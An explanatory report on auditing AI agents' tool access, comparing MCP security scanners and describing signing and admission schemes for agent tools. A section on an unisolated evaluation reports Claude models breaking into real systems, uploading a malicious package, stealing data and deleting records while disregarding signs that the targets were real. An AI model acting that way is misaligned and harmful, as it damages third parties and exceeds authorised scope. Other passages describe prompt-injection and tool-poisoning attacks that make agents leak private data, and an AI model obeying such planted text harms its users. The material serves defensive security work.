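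The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of all deployed MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security problems, so that staff can respond quickly when somebody discloses a flaw. It also recommends regular network scans for MCP servers that are unapproved, require no login, have known flaws or have unregulated connections to the internet. Staff should compare each scan with earlier ones because servers may change the network ports they use.

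The NSA also warns that a server users already trust can often gain new abilities without anyone's approval. But the inventory it describes doesn't list input schemas, so the inventory could stay the same when an existing tool gains a parameter.

OWASP has two ranked lists of risks relevant to agents, but neither specifies what an organisation should record in its inventory. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), released in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 specialists, includes misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and weaknesses in the supply chain. A separate list for MCP, which OWASP still describes as a beta version, includes permissions that grow over time, missing activity logs, and "shadow" servers that operate outside an organisation's security rules.

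Another OWASP report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, is closer to a checklist. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, an inventory should cover frameworks, MCP servers, connectors and registries, along with each agent's owner, identity and tool permissions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents. Developers often run these on their own computers, so a central inventory can easily miss them.

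NIST, the US standards institute, has not yet published comparable advice for agents. It is preparing *control overlays*, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls, adapted from a general baseline. NIST proposes five for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, it had posted an annotated outline only for predictive AI by 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project that day to comply with an executive order, so older references use the name COSAiS.

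The two government documents set no fixed interval for checking an inventory. "Periodically" could mean every day or every year, and at least half of the registry's servers that changed at all did so on the day of their first release. The joint guidance illustrates the danger with a fictional procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviews only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one of its minor tools gains its power to change contracts and approve payments. A review after each change to a tool, server or permission would address this danger better than a scheduled review, but the organisation would first have to notice the change.

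### Where each entry comes from

Together, these documents cover seven layers of what an agent can reach. No single place shows all seven, so an auditor has to combine information from the source code, the configuration and the running system.

| Layer | Where an auditor reads it | What can be missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and versions | Dependency files and installed packages | Settings that change what the same version does |
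| Registered functions | Source code and the definitions sent to the model | In the code, tools that a program adds while running |
| Connected servers and their tools | Configuration for the servers, `tools/list` for the tools | Servers in other configuration files; tools that another login would reveal |
| Parameters | Input schemas | Values that the code accepts but the schema doesn't mention |
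| Logins and keys | Configuration, and the service that issued the login | In the configuration, the full extent of what a login opens |
| Network and file access | Sandbox and firewall settings, and tests in the running system | In the settings, mistakes that leave a rule without effect |
| Other agents | Configuration and logs of calls between agents | Helper agents that an agent creates for a single task |

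An auditor can find functions by reading the source code without running it, but this won't show which tools a remote server will offer later. Configuration files give the server's address. NHI Management Group, an industry site about the credentials that software uses, advises looking for MCP servers in source code repositories, deployment files, and the settings of running systems.

Some MCP servers are not in any of the places an auditor knows to search. Microsoft's *MCP09* recommends a rule for its Azure cloud service that blocks any MCP server without an approval tag. It also recommends tagging each server with its owner and security review, and running regular queries to find servers that are unapproved or no longer have an owner. The approval tag records that somebody accepted the server, but not which tools it offered at the time. The queries cover only what an organisation runs in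 Azure, so they would miss a server on a developer's laptop. A network scan may miss it too, because a client can communicate with a local server without opening a network port.

In the running system, an auditor can request the tool list using the agent's own login and examine the logs. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Logs show which tools the model used, but not unneeded tools it has never called. The joint guidance also warns that tools may act outside the system's monitoring, in which case the logs record the call but not everything the tool then did.

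### A record before and after a fix

The table uses the download helper in Semantic Kernel to show what a detailed record might contain. It is based on published facts about the .NET version, in which a stray annotation exposed the helper to the model. The middle column covers developers who couldn't upgrade and followed the official advice to filter calls.

| Field | Before the fix | Before the fix, with a filter | After the fix |
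|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Below 1.71.0 | Below 1.71.0 | 1.71.0 or later |
| Plugin | `SessionsPythonPlugin` | `SessionsPythonPlugin` | `SessionsPythonPlugin` |
| Function | `DownloadFileAsync` | `DownloadFileAsync` | `DownloadFileAsync` |
| Annotation | Present | Present | Removed |
| Advertised to the model by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can call it | The model and the developer's code | The model and the developer's code | The developer's code |
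| Destinations the model can choose | Any path on the host | Paths on the allowlist | None |
| Where it runs | On the host, outside the sandbox | On the host, outside the sandbox | On the host, outside the sandbox |

The first two columns have the same tool with the same definition, so an auditor who compared only tool lists could not tell the protected agent from the unprotected one. The auditor would have to find the filter in the application's code. The last row explains why the flaw was so serious, but it is the same in every column.

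NIST's vulnerability entry omits the annotation, so the table also draws on Microsoft's account. A complete record would also include the agent's owner, the permissions of the account it runs under, and its network access, which differ between installations.

### What a bill of materials records

Many organisations already keep, or ask their suppliers for, a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a detailed list of the components in a piece of software. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), the idea came from manufacturing, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised it for software in 2018. An SBOM gives each component's origin and dependencies, and refers to its known vulnerabilities. The joint guidance on agents recommends consulting CISA's advice on SBOMs when buying an agent system.

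Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to language models, was on the Python package index for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Dozens of agent frameworks depend on LiteLLM, so a developer could have installed it without choosing it themselves. An organisation with current software bills of materials (SBOMs) could have searched them for the compromised version instead of inspecting each agent.

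Governments have extended the software bill of materials (SBOM) to AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their dependencies, including data, because AI is software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (May 2026) published a minimum set of AI elements, grouped into clusters, that organisations should add to the ordinary elements of an SBOM.

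*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a guide for manufacturers from the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists what an AI-BOM records: models and their versions, training data and its origin, software and infrastructure, and APIs and external services. A local MCP server could therefore appear as a software package, and a remote one as an external service. But an entry for a package or service doesn't show which of its functions the model can call or which parameters the model controls.

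For an agent using the vulnerable version of Semantic Kernel, an SBOM would have listed the package and its version number. No public vulnerability entry covered that version before February 2026, so the SBOM would have given no cause for concern, even though every request to the model could already include the download helper's definition.

An SBOM also describes the software only as it was when somebody generated the SBOM. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft argues that developers should generate SBOMs for AI at several points, because each stage of a model's development adds or changes data, model weights, code or settings. For agents, even a new SBOM for every release would miss some changes. Codacy's *What Is an AgBOM?* points out that a coding agent can gain tools, logins or autonomy without a code change.

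Codacy, which sells code-checking tools, promotes an *agent bill of materials*. It would list the coding agents used in an organisation's software development and each one's tools, models and permissions. OWASP began to formalise the idea in 2025 as part of its Agent Observability Standard.

Two open-source programs with nearly identical names already produce such lists. PyPI's *AgentBOM* describes a small program that reads an agent's source code and configuration. It finds models, frameworks, prompts and MCP settings, records the names of secret keys but not their values, and reports risky abilities such as running shell commands. It is safe to use on untrusted code because it doesn't run any of it, but it can't list a remote server's tools, which aren't in those files.

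The other program, described in PyPI's *agent-bom*, starts from known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerable package, the program reports which agents use the package, which logins it exposes and which MCP tools an attacker could reach through it. A security team could use this to decide which agents to repair first. One of the program's rules flags a server that has more than five tools and a severe vulnerability, and another flags tools that can run commands.

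### Weighing the entries

Manadhata and Wing's attack-surface measure, introduced earlier, is an older way to turn such an inventory into a measurement. If *r* is a resource's ratio of damage to effort, the attack surface is three sums, one each for methods (functions that take input or give output), channels (such as network connections) and data (such as files):

(Σ *r*(methods), Σ *r*(channels), Σ *r*(data)).

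They estimated the damage an attacker could do through a method from the privileges it runs with, and the effort from the access rights the attacker needs to use it. A method that runs with administrator privileges and requires no login therefore counts for much more than one that runs with few privileges and is open only to administrators.

In the calendar agent, `create_event` is a method, the link to the mail service is a channel, and the calendars are data. Prompt injection reduces the effort an attacker needs to use any of them, because a stranger can influence the agent by sending an invitation, without a login. The damage then depends largely on the privileges of the agent's own login, so an inventory that omits logins leaves out much of what an auditor needs to estimate that damage.

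The measure has limits when applied to agents. The ratios depend on judgement, and each sum treats the resources as separate, so two tools that are dangerous only in combination add no more to the total than two unrelated tools.

### When tools run code or work together

If an agent can run code or shell commands, its tool list may show this as a single entry, such as `execute_command`. The agent's reach through that entry depends on the programs installed on the machine, the files and logins it can access, and the network. If the agent can also download packages, it can add programs that were missing when the auditor made the list. An inventory for such an agent therefore has to describe the environment where the code runs. The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's controls and explicitly blocking any files and internal networks the tool doesn't need. An auditor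 can then record those limits and test them.

File access also matters for tools with a narrow purpose. In another fictional case from the joint guidance, an organisation gives an agent that installs security updates permission to write almost anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. An inventory that described this agent only as an installer of updates would not have shown that it could delete the logs.

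Combinations of tools are harder to record because there are so many. An agent with 20 tools has 380 possible sequences of two different tools, and 6,840 of three. The joint guidance warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, turning a minor error into a major problem.

The NSA describes two cases in which researchers found dangerous combinations of tools. In one, users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their repositories. An attacker could have the agent read private content with one tool and publish it in a public repository with another. In the other, an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose tool descriptions steered it into exposing the user's messages. A review of the WhatsApp server alone would not have explained the leak, because the cause was the other server on the same client.

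An organisation can limit such combinations without listing each one. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a tool that fetches weather forecasts is kept apart from one that opens health records. It also suggests sending outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses. An inventory that recorded each tool's group and permitted addresses would help a reviewer find agents that cross these boundaries. This approach works less well for an assistant that people use for everything, because its value comes from combining private and public information.

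Other agents can extend an agent's reach. According to the joint guidance, an attacker who compromises one agent can affect another that fully trusts it. An agent's record therefore has to name the agents it can instruct and those whose output it accepts. This is difficult when agents create helpers for a single task, because a helper may have finished before the next inventory.

### An environment that was not isolated

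Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows what can happen when a record of network access is wrong. Anthropic had tested how well Claude models could break into computers by having them retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. In four of these exercises, all built by the same outside partner, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the real internet.

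The models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package index, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records.

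A list of the models' tools would not have revealed the mistake, because a tool that runs commands has the same name, description and schema whether or not its machine is connected to the internet. The sentence in the prompt described the intended isolation but did not enforce it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, though it also faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task recklessly.

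The prompts also left out which systems the exercise covered. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise's network. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Finding out afterwards what the models had reached took a great deal of work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have had internet access. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case among them in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other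 case of similar or greater severity. Trying to open an outside connection from inside each environment before any model started work would probably have exposed the misconfiguration with far less work.

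## How accurate are the scanners that look for risky tools?

An inventory lists an agent's tools, but somebody still has to work out which could do harm. Reading every tool's code by hand is slow, so researchers and security companies have built scanners that automate part of the work. A scanner can flag a harmless tool or miss a dangerous one. Few published studies measure both kinds of error on servers that the researchers didn't choose or build for the study.

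### Three ways to find out what a tool can do

The simplest scanners search code and tool definitions for patterns. A rule might look for `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts another program, and label any tool containing it as able to run commands. This takes seconds and works even on servers that won't start. But the rule can't distinguish a tool that always runs the same safe command from one that runs whatever the model supplies. Kraishan's scanner worked this way, and only 56 per cent of the findings checked by hand were real.

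Other scanners trace data through the code, starting from a parameter that the model controls and following its value through each assignment and function call. If the value reaches a dangerous operation without passing a suitable check, the scanner reports the path. In Semantic Kernel's hotel finder, such a path led from the city's name to the point where the framework ran it as code. Tracing depends on a good list of dangerous operations, and the scanner can lose track of the value when the code passes it to an outside library.

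Pattern matching and tracing are forms of *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. *Dynamic analysis* runs the server, usually in a sandbox, and records what happens. Many dynamic scanners monitor *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Monitoring these calls works for any programming language and covers what libraries do. But dynamic analysis shows only what the server does with the inputs tried, and many servers won't run without a login or an outside service.

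### Nine vulnerable servers and no harmless ones

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that combines pattern matching with a sandbox. Its rulebook maps patterns to capabilities such as reading files, writing files and running commands. The scanner weights each capability it finds, adds up a risk score, and suggests precautions, such as giving the server read-only access to the folders it needs. In dynamic mode, it runs the server in a container, sends hostile inputs to the server's tools, and records system calls, file access and network connections.

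The researchers tried both modes on a public collection of nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because this scanner's static mode can't read JavaScript. Those misses are therefore weak evidence about pattern matching in general. The scanner gave the seven servers a static score of zero, which a hurried user could mistake for a clean result.

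The dynamic result is hard to interpret because the test included no harmless servers for comparison. A program that flagged every server it ran would also have scored nine out of nine. The scores also give some reason for doubt, because five of the JavaScript servers received exactly 60.7 even though their faults ranged from planted instructions to outdated packages. The scanner may have been reacting to something all five had in common, such as ordinary JavaScript startup activity.

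*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) shows how misleading a test without harmless controls can be. In one test, a rule engine that watches system calls flagged every attack, but it also flagged every harmless session because its default rules reacted to the agent program's normal behaviour. In another, Cisco's MCP scanner, using only its pattern rules for tool definitions, flagged 15.9 per cent of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3 per cent of the harmless ones, so its warnings were no better than chance.

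### Two detection rates for one dataset

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard also ran mcp-sec-audit on MCPTox, a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks built around 45 real servers. They report that the scanner flagged 367 of the 491 samples, a detection rate of 74.7 per cent. They also report a rate of 100 per cent, which leaves out the other 124 samples, whose descriptions had no explicit sign of a capability. This higher rate is close to true by definition, since a scanner that searches for such signs will find them where they are present.

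Even the lower figure counts a sample as detected if the scanner found any capability in it, so it doesn't show how many attacks the scanner recognised. A poisoned tool that writes files counts even if the scanner overlooked the planted instructions. Of the 663 capabilities the scanner reported, 179 were file writing and only 87 were prompt injection.

The risk ratings were also low. Every rated sample was rated low or medium risk, and none of the nine vulnerable servers was rated above high. One use the researchers suggest is an automatic check that blocks a code change when the rating is critical. That check would have let through everything in both tests.

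### Following planted values to the model

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, which looks for data that a tool passes to the model. SandScope plants unique marker values in files, tool arguments and environment variables (settings that often hold secret keys). It then calls the tools and searches for the markers in the text the model would receive. Separately, it reads the tool definitions and labels the capabilities they declare.

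In a test on 30 small programs, SandScope detected 16 of the 18 that had something to find and flagged none of the 12 harmless ones. Real servers were much harder to run. SandScope could attempt 91 of 100 popular repositories and complete a first scan of 35. It then tried to run those 35 again and make further calls, avoiding tools that looked destructive. It could run 33, and in 12 of those, at least one marker reached the model.

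A marker that reaches the model doesn't always indicate a vulnerability. A tool in one repository returned a planted environment variable, so it could have revealed a real key. A tool in another only repeated the caller's own argument in an error message. SandScope reports both as data flows, and a person has to decide whether they matter.

Tan and colleagues also compared declared with observed network access in the 33 repositories.

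| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Definitions declare network access** | 5 | 14 |
| **Definitions don't declare it** | 4 | 10 |

The 14 repositories in the top right may well use the network when given the right login or arguments. The four in the bottom left deserve an auditor's attention first. In one of them, a desktop tool tried to contact an outside host although nothing in its definition suggested network access. The definitions in these four may be incomplete, or SandScope may have mislabelled them.

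### Testing servers on the open internet

Most scanners work on published source code, which can differ from what an operator runs. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead. In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including package registries and public logs of website certificates, and sent an opening request to each address found. This confirmed 640 MCP servers, of which 414 responded well enough for full testing.

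The testing program, Corvus, has 34 modules. Thirteen examine a server's description of itself, and 21 send it requests and look for suspicious responses. Padilla did not run the modules that try to overload a server. Each finding received a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Padilla reviewed those of 70 or more by hand. This led to 68 security advisories. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give developers time to fix the flaws.

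Some of the evidence is indirect, because Padilla avoided retrieving private data. One server's tool for fetching web addresses seemed able to reach an internal service where the server's cloud provider keeps login details. Requests to that service took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. The delay suggests the server tried to connect, but doesn't show that it could have returned login details.

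In the study, 91.8 per cent of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. A server without OAuth can still restrict access by requiring a fixed key or token. Padilla counted the servers that offered tools without any login in only one search, where they made up 106 of 464, or 23 per cent. Padilla also states that testing covered only servers that required no login, which would leave out many that use OAuth.

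The 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running commands without a login, though one server can offer several. The set of servers also changed quickly, with 193 of the 464 confirmed on 21 July gone three days later. Padilla acknowledges that one person did all the checking and that nobody has yet measured how often the modules are wrong.

### 253 bugs in 118 servers

*Fuzzing* means sending a program many varied inputs to see whether any cause problems. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool can return a private file without crashing. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses each tool's definition to determine what counts as a problem. For example, if a parameter should name a file in the workspace, ToFu tries paths outside the workspace.

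In ToFu, a language model reads a tool's definition, chooses suitable checks from a fixed set of 74, and suggests the first inputs. An ordinary program then varies those inputs for 60 seconds per tool, and the checks determine whether something went wrong. For Python servers, ToFu also records operations such as opening a file. For other servers, it relies mainly on what the tool returns, especially whether the tool accepts an input it should have refused.

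ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and read the code to work out what the developer had intended. They rejected 103 candidates, so about 80 per cent were real. Another 152 were duplicates, which left 253 distinct bugs in 118 servers.

Most of these bugs don't let a model reach anything new. In 115, the tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58, a caller could insert misleading text into the server's logs. But 64 gave access to files outside the intended folder, and three let a caller run commands.

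The 118 servers are 43 per cent of the 273 that Ananto and colleagues count as tested, but those 273 were not a random sample. The researchers began with 1,404 suitable repositories and kept only servers that could complete at least one call in the test environment, which excluded most servers that need an account with an outside service.

The researchers measured some of what ToFu misses. Three identical runs each produced about 430 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Running all 74 checks on every tool, instead of letting the language model choose which to run, revealed 13 more real bugs but also produced many false reports. During testing, four servers affected the researchers' machine, and one of them deleted files outside its workspace.

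### Confirming a flaw through an agent

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard for what counts as a finding. Its scanner looks for command injection, access to files outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery by tracing data from a tool's parameters to dangerous operations. It then connects an agent to the server, and a language model writes and revises requests until the agent triggers the suspected flaw. In the main survey, a flaw counted only if a planted value reached the dangerous operation and had a visible effect.

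VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, 67 of which had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared. The researchers also tested it on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged harmless. It raised no false alarms and missed ten of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7 per cent.

The miss rate looks lower than it should because VIPER-MCP itself had found the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. According to the paper, the ten misses involved types of flaw that the scanner doesn't cover, so they must all be among the other 63 servers. It therefore missed about 16 per cent of the flaws that other people had found.

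Ananto and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether VIPER-MCP avoids false alarms. They ran it on their own 273 servers, and it confirmed exploits in 11. In four of these, the exploited tool was meant to run code or commands supplied by the caller. Sun, Kang and colleagues exclude such tools from their definition of a vulnerability, so these four would be false alarms under that definition.

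### The same servers, scanned differently

Ananto and colleagues' comparison shows how much the choice of scanner affects the result. All the methods in the table examined the same 273 servers.

| Method | Servers flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asked to review each tool | 119 |
| ToFu, after manual checking | 118 |
| CodeQL, a general-purpose scanner that traces data | 95 |
| ToolFuzz, which tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly | 92 |
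| VIPER-MCP, tracing only | 48 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 46 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed through an agent | 11 |

Of the 273 servers, 206 were flagged by at least one method. The table doesn't rank the scanners by accuracy, because they look for different things. Many of CodeQL's alerts were unrelated to tool arguments, and some of Cisco's rules flag a tool because words in its definition suggest it is powerful, whether or not it has a flaw.

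Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, made a fairer comparison by trying to reproduce every scanner's reports on the same 100 servers. They confirmed 19 per cent of the reports from Semgrep, a widely used pattern scanner, and 37 per cent of those from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Cisco's scanner made two reports, both wrong. The researchers' own scanner, SCAN-MCP, did best, with 124 of its 150 reports (83 per cent) confirmed. Some of the other 26 may be real, because the researchers counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked the login or service needed to test it.

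SCAN-MCP achieves this precision by discarding doubtful reports, some of which are correct. When the researchers turned its filters off, they confirmed 168 findings, 44 more than with the filters on, but had to review 519 reports. A team with little time might accept missing those findings, while a team approving a server for sensitive work might prefer the longer list.

SCAN-MCP also looks for tools on the same server that are dangerous only in combination. It reported 20 such cases in the sample, and the researchers reproduced 19. When they called only the last tool in each sequence, the harmful effect never occurred.

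### Tools built to deceive

Most of these scanners look for mistakes by honest developers. Malicious tools are harder to catch because attackers can choose wording and code that the rules don't cover. In September 2025, *When MCP Servers Attack* tested mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers built for the study, and the scanner detected four. Its developers have since changed it considerably.

Scanners for agent skills have similar problems. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a Cisco scanner detected 2.5 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of harmless ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, detected 25.3 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the harmless skills. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 published skills and found that they disagreed about 23,702 (38 per cent). An organisation that accepts any skill with a clean report could therefore make quite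 different decisions depending on its scanner.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

The studies differ both in what they count and in how they check it.

| Scanner | What counts as a finding | Main result | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-sec-audit | A capability, such as writing files | 9 of 9 vulnerable servers | Not measured | None among the 9 servers |
| SandScope | A planted value that reaches the model | 12 of 33 repositories | 0 of 12 harmless test programs | 2 of 18 test programs |
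| Corvus | A suspicious response; manual review for advisories | 68 advisories from 414 servers | Not measured | Not measured |
| ToFu | A broken limit implied by the definition | 118 of 273 servers | 103 of 508 candidates | Partly measured |
| VIPER-MCP | A flaw triggered through an agent | 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories | 0 of 130 harmless servers | 10 of 130 vulnerable servers |
| SCAN-MCP | A harmful effect reproduced by hand | 124 findings in 100 servers | 26 of 150 reports unconfirmed | Not measured overall |

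The share of MCP servers found vulnerable is 43 per cent in ToFu's results and at most 0.3 per cent in VIPER-MCP's, but they cover different flaws and servers. ToFu counts minor faults and leaves out servers that wouldn't run. VIPER-MCP counts only three types of serious flaw, and only those it could trigger, as a share of every repository collected. DCIChecker instead counts mismatches between definitions and code, and MCP-FSD counts access to files outside an estimated boundary.

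*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners flag 96.89 per cent of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were true. Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers and obtained 27,123 reports, but they warn against using this total to measure how common vulnerabilities are.

Studies can use the same label for different measurements. Padilla lists 47 of 414 servers under tool poisoning, while Kraishan's scanner, which checked only for hidden instructions, found no cases. Padilla's category also includes servers whose tool list changed between two requests without a notice, which an ordinary update can cause.

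## What can be attested about an agent's tools?

A scanner's report is useful to the person who ran the scanner, but anyone else has to trust it or repeat the work. An *attestation* is a statement about a piece of software, signed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this statement, but not that the statement is true.

Researchers have proposed attesting to several facts about an agent's tools, from the publisher's identity to the code a server is running when the agent calls it. Most of these facts do not show what the code can do once it runs.

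### Who published a server

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, examined 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 per cent had users run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. Someone who follows such a guide can't easily tell a genuine server from a copy with a similar name.

The AttestMCP proposal gives each server a *capability certificate*, a signed document with the server's identifier, its permitted capabilities, the issuer and an expiry date. Companies that make agent applications would issue the certificates and recognise one another's. Before issuing one, a company would check that the applicant controls a web domain or an account at a package registry. Later messages carry a code that lets the client detect forgeries, and a timestamp that stops an attacker from resending old messages.

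"Capabilities" here means broad features, as MCP uses the term. The example certificate lists `resources` and `tools`, so its holder could later add a tool for deleting files without a new certificate. A client would learn which server it had reached, but not which tools anyone had approved.

Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios on five servers with three models from 2024. The attacks succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time with ordinary MCP and 12.4 per cent with AttestMCP. AttestMCP also labels text from a server and asks the user before data passes from one server to another, so these figures don't show how much its certificates contributed to the drop.

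One result is also hard to reconcile with the rest. The reported success rate under AttestMCP for attacks that spread between servers is 8.7 per cent. But in a separate comparison, AttestMCP's default of asking the user gave 31.7 per cent. Only a complete ban on data flow between servers gave 8.7 per cent, and the ban cut the share of tasks completed from 94.2 to 61.8 per cent.

AttestMCP doesn't protect against a certified server that misbehaves. Signed catalogues of agent skills have the same limit, because a signature proves who published a skill's exact bytes but not what the skill does when it runs (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*).

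### Whether a definition is the approved one

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose in *ETDI*, applies signatures to individual tools. The publisher signs the whole definition, including the description, schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change to it requires a new version and a new signature. The client then works as follows:

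1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
2. If the tool is new, it asks the user for approval and stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
3. If a later definition has a higher version number, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it logs possible tampering and asks again.

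A client can already do much of this by pinning definitions, without help from publishers. The signature adds evidence that a changed definition came from the same publisher as the old one. But ETDI prompts for approval of every change, whereas the rule in *SchemaCaps* does so mainly when a schema allows something new.

In a second version of ETDI, an identity provider (a service that handles logins for many websites) issues a token tied to a particular version of a tool. Clients then don't need to manage every publisher's keys, and the provider can cancel a token after a break-in.

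ETDI's signature covers a tool's definition but not the code behind it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose operator changes the server's code so that it also searches the user's documents. The operator keeps the old version number to avoid a new approval. If the signed definition also stays the same, all the client's checks will pass.

One proposed partial remedy is to include a hash of the service's *API contract*, a machine-readable description of the operations behind the tool. Adding an operation would change the hash and force a new version. However, an operator can change what an existing operation does without changing the contract. The line added to `postmark-mcp` was such a change, and repeated test calls probably wouldn't have revealed it either.

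Bhatt and colleagues built ETDI into a modified copy of MCP's Python development kit. They analyse its security through reasoning and report no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how users respond to the prompts.

### Whether the client admitted only listed tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) separates the decision to connect to a server from the decision to use its tools. The server publishes a signed statement at a fixed web address. The statement gives the server's identity, publisher and version, the key that signed it, and a *clearance*, which is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The levels are ranked, for example as public, internal, confidential and restricted, and an organisation can define its own.

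The client holds a set of trusted keys, each with a list of the levels it may vouch for. In the strict edition of the software, this set is locked once the program has started, so an attacker can't add a key later. Before using a server, the client makes these checks and stops at the first failure:

1. It fetches the statement and confirms that it is properly formed.
2. It confirms that the statement is meant for an MCP server, has a signature and names a signing key.
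3. It looks for that key among its trusted keys and checks that the key hasn't expired.
4. It checks that the key may vouch for the level the statement claims.
5. It verifies the signature.
6. It compares the server's level with the level the task requires.
7. If the statement lists permitted addresses, it checks that the server's address is one of them.

The fourth check stops a publisher from signing a statement that gives its own server a higher level. The seventh stops an attacker from copying a genuine statement to another address. Metere added the seventh check after adversarial tests exposed this gap in an earlier version.

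A server that passes is admitted, but the model can use only the tools on a closed list of names that the operator keeps for that server. On every call, the client repeats the clearance check, compares the requested name with the list, and refuses an unlisted tool before sending anything. The framework in the calendar example lacked this comparison, which is why the model could call `delete_event`.

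The work began when Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no clearance statement for the server, so the client had none to check. Instead, Enclawed wrote and signed an extension that registers the server's address at the "internal" level and lists a few tools for reading and drafting mail, such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If planted text leads the model to request an unlisted tool, such as one that deletes every message, the client refuses, even if Google's server offers it.

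In this case, the protection comes from the client's own list and requires nothing from Google. Any developer of an agent application could write one today.

The client also keeps a log of its decisions and links each entry to the previous one by a hash, so an auditor can detect whether anyone has removed or altered an entry. The four types of entry cover admitted servers, refused servers, warnings, and refused tools. The log doesn't show which permitted tools ran, so an auditor would need a separate record of calls for that.

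All 48 automated tests passed. In a larger test, a language model generated 27,025 different disguised or misspelt tool names and 14,378 forged statements, and the client refused them all. Metere points out that a cleverer model would have done no better, because the client accepts only names that exactly match its list, and the model had no trusted signing key. The results therefore show that the program applies its rules correctly, but they don't measure how much harm the rules would prevent. In a live test with Google's server, the client sent a listed call and refused an unlisted one.

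The list contains only tool names, so a tool that gains a parameter stays on it and the drift goes unnoticed. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which could use the server's verified identity to match each tool with its earlier definition. The statement has no expiry date, there is no quick way to cancel a compromised key, and one level covers all of a server's tools. An admitted server can also misuse a permitted tool.

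The system Metere describes and tests is a product of his own company, Enclawed, which ships it in two editions. The strict edition refuses a server that fails the checks, while the open edition warns and lets the application continue.

### Where the code came from

*Build provenance* is a signed record of how a software package was built. SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, covers the source code, build system, build settings and dependencies. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes two related systems, in-toto and Sigstore. in-toto lets a checker confirm that a package went through the expected steps. Sigstore ties each signature to an identity the signer already has, such as an account with a code-hosting service, and records the signature in a public log.

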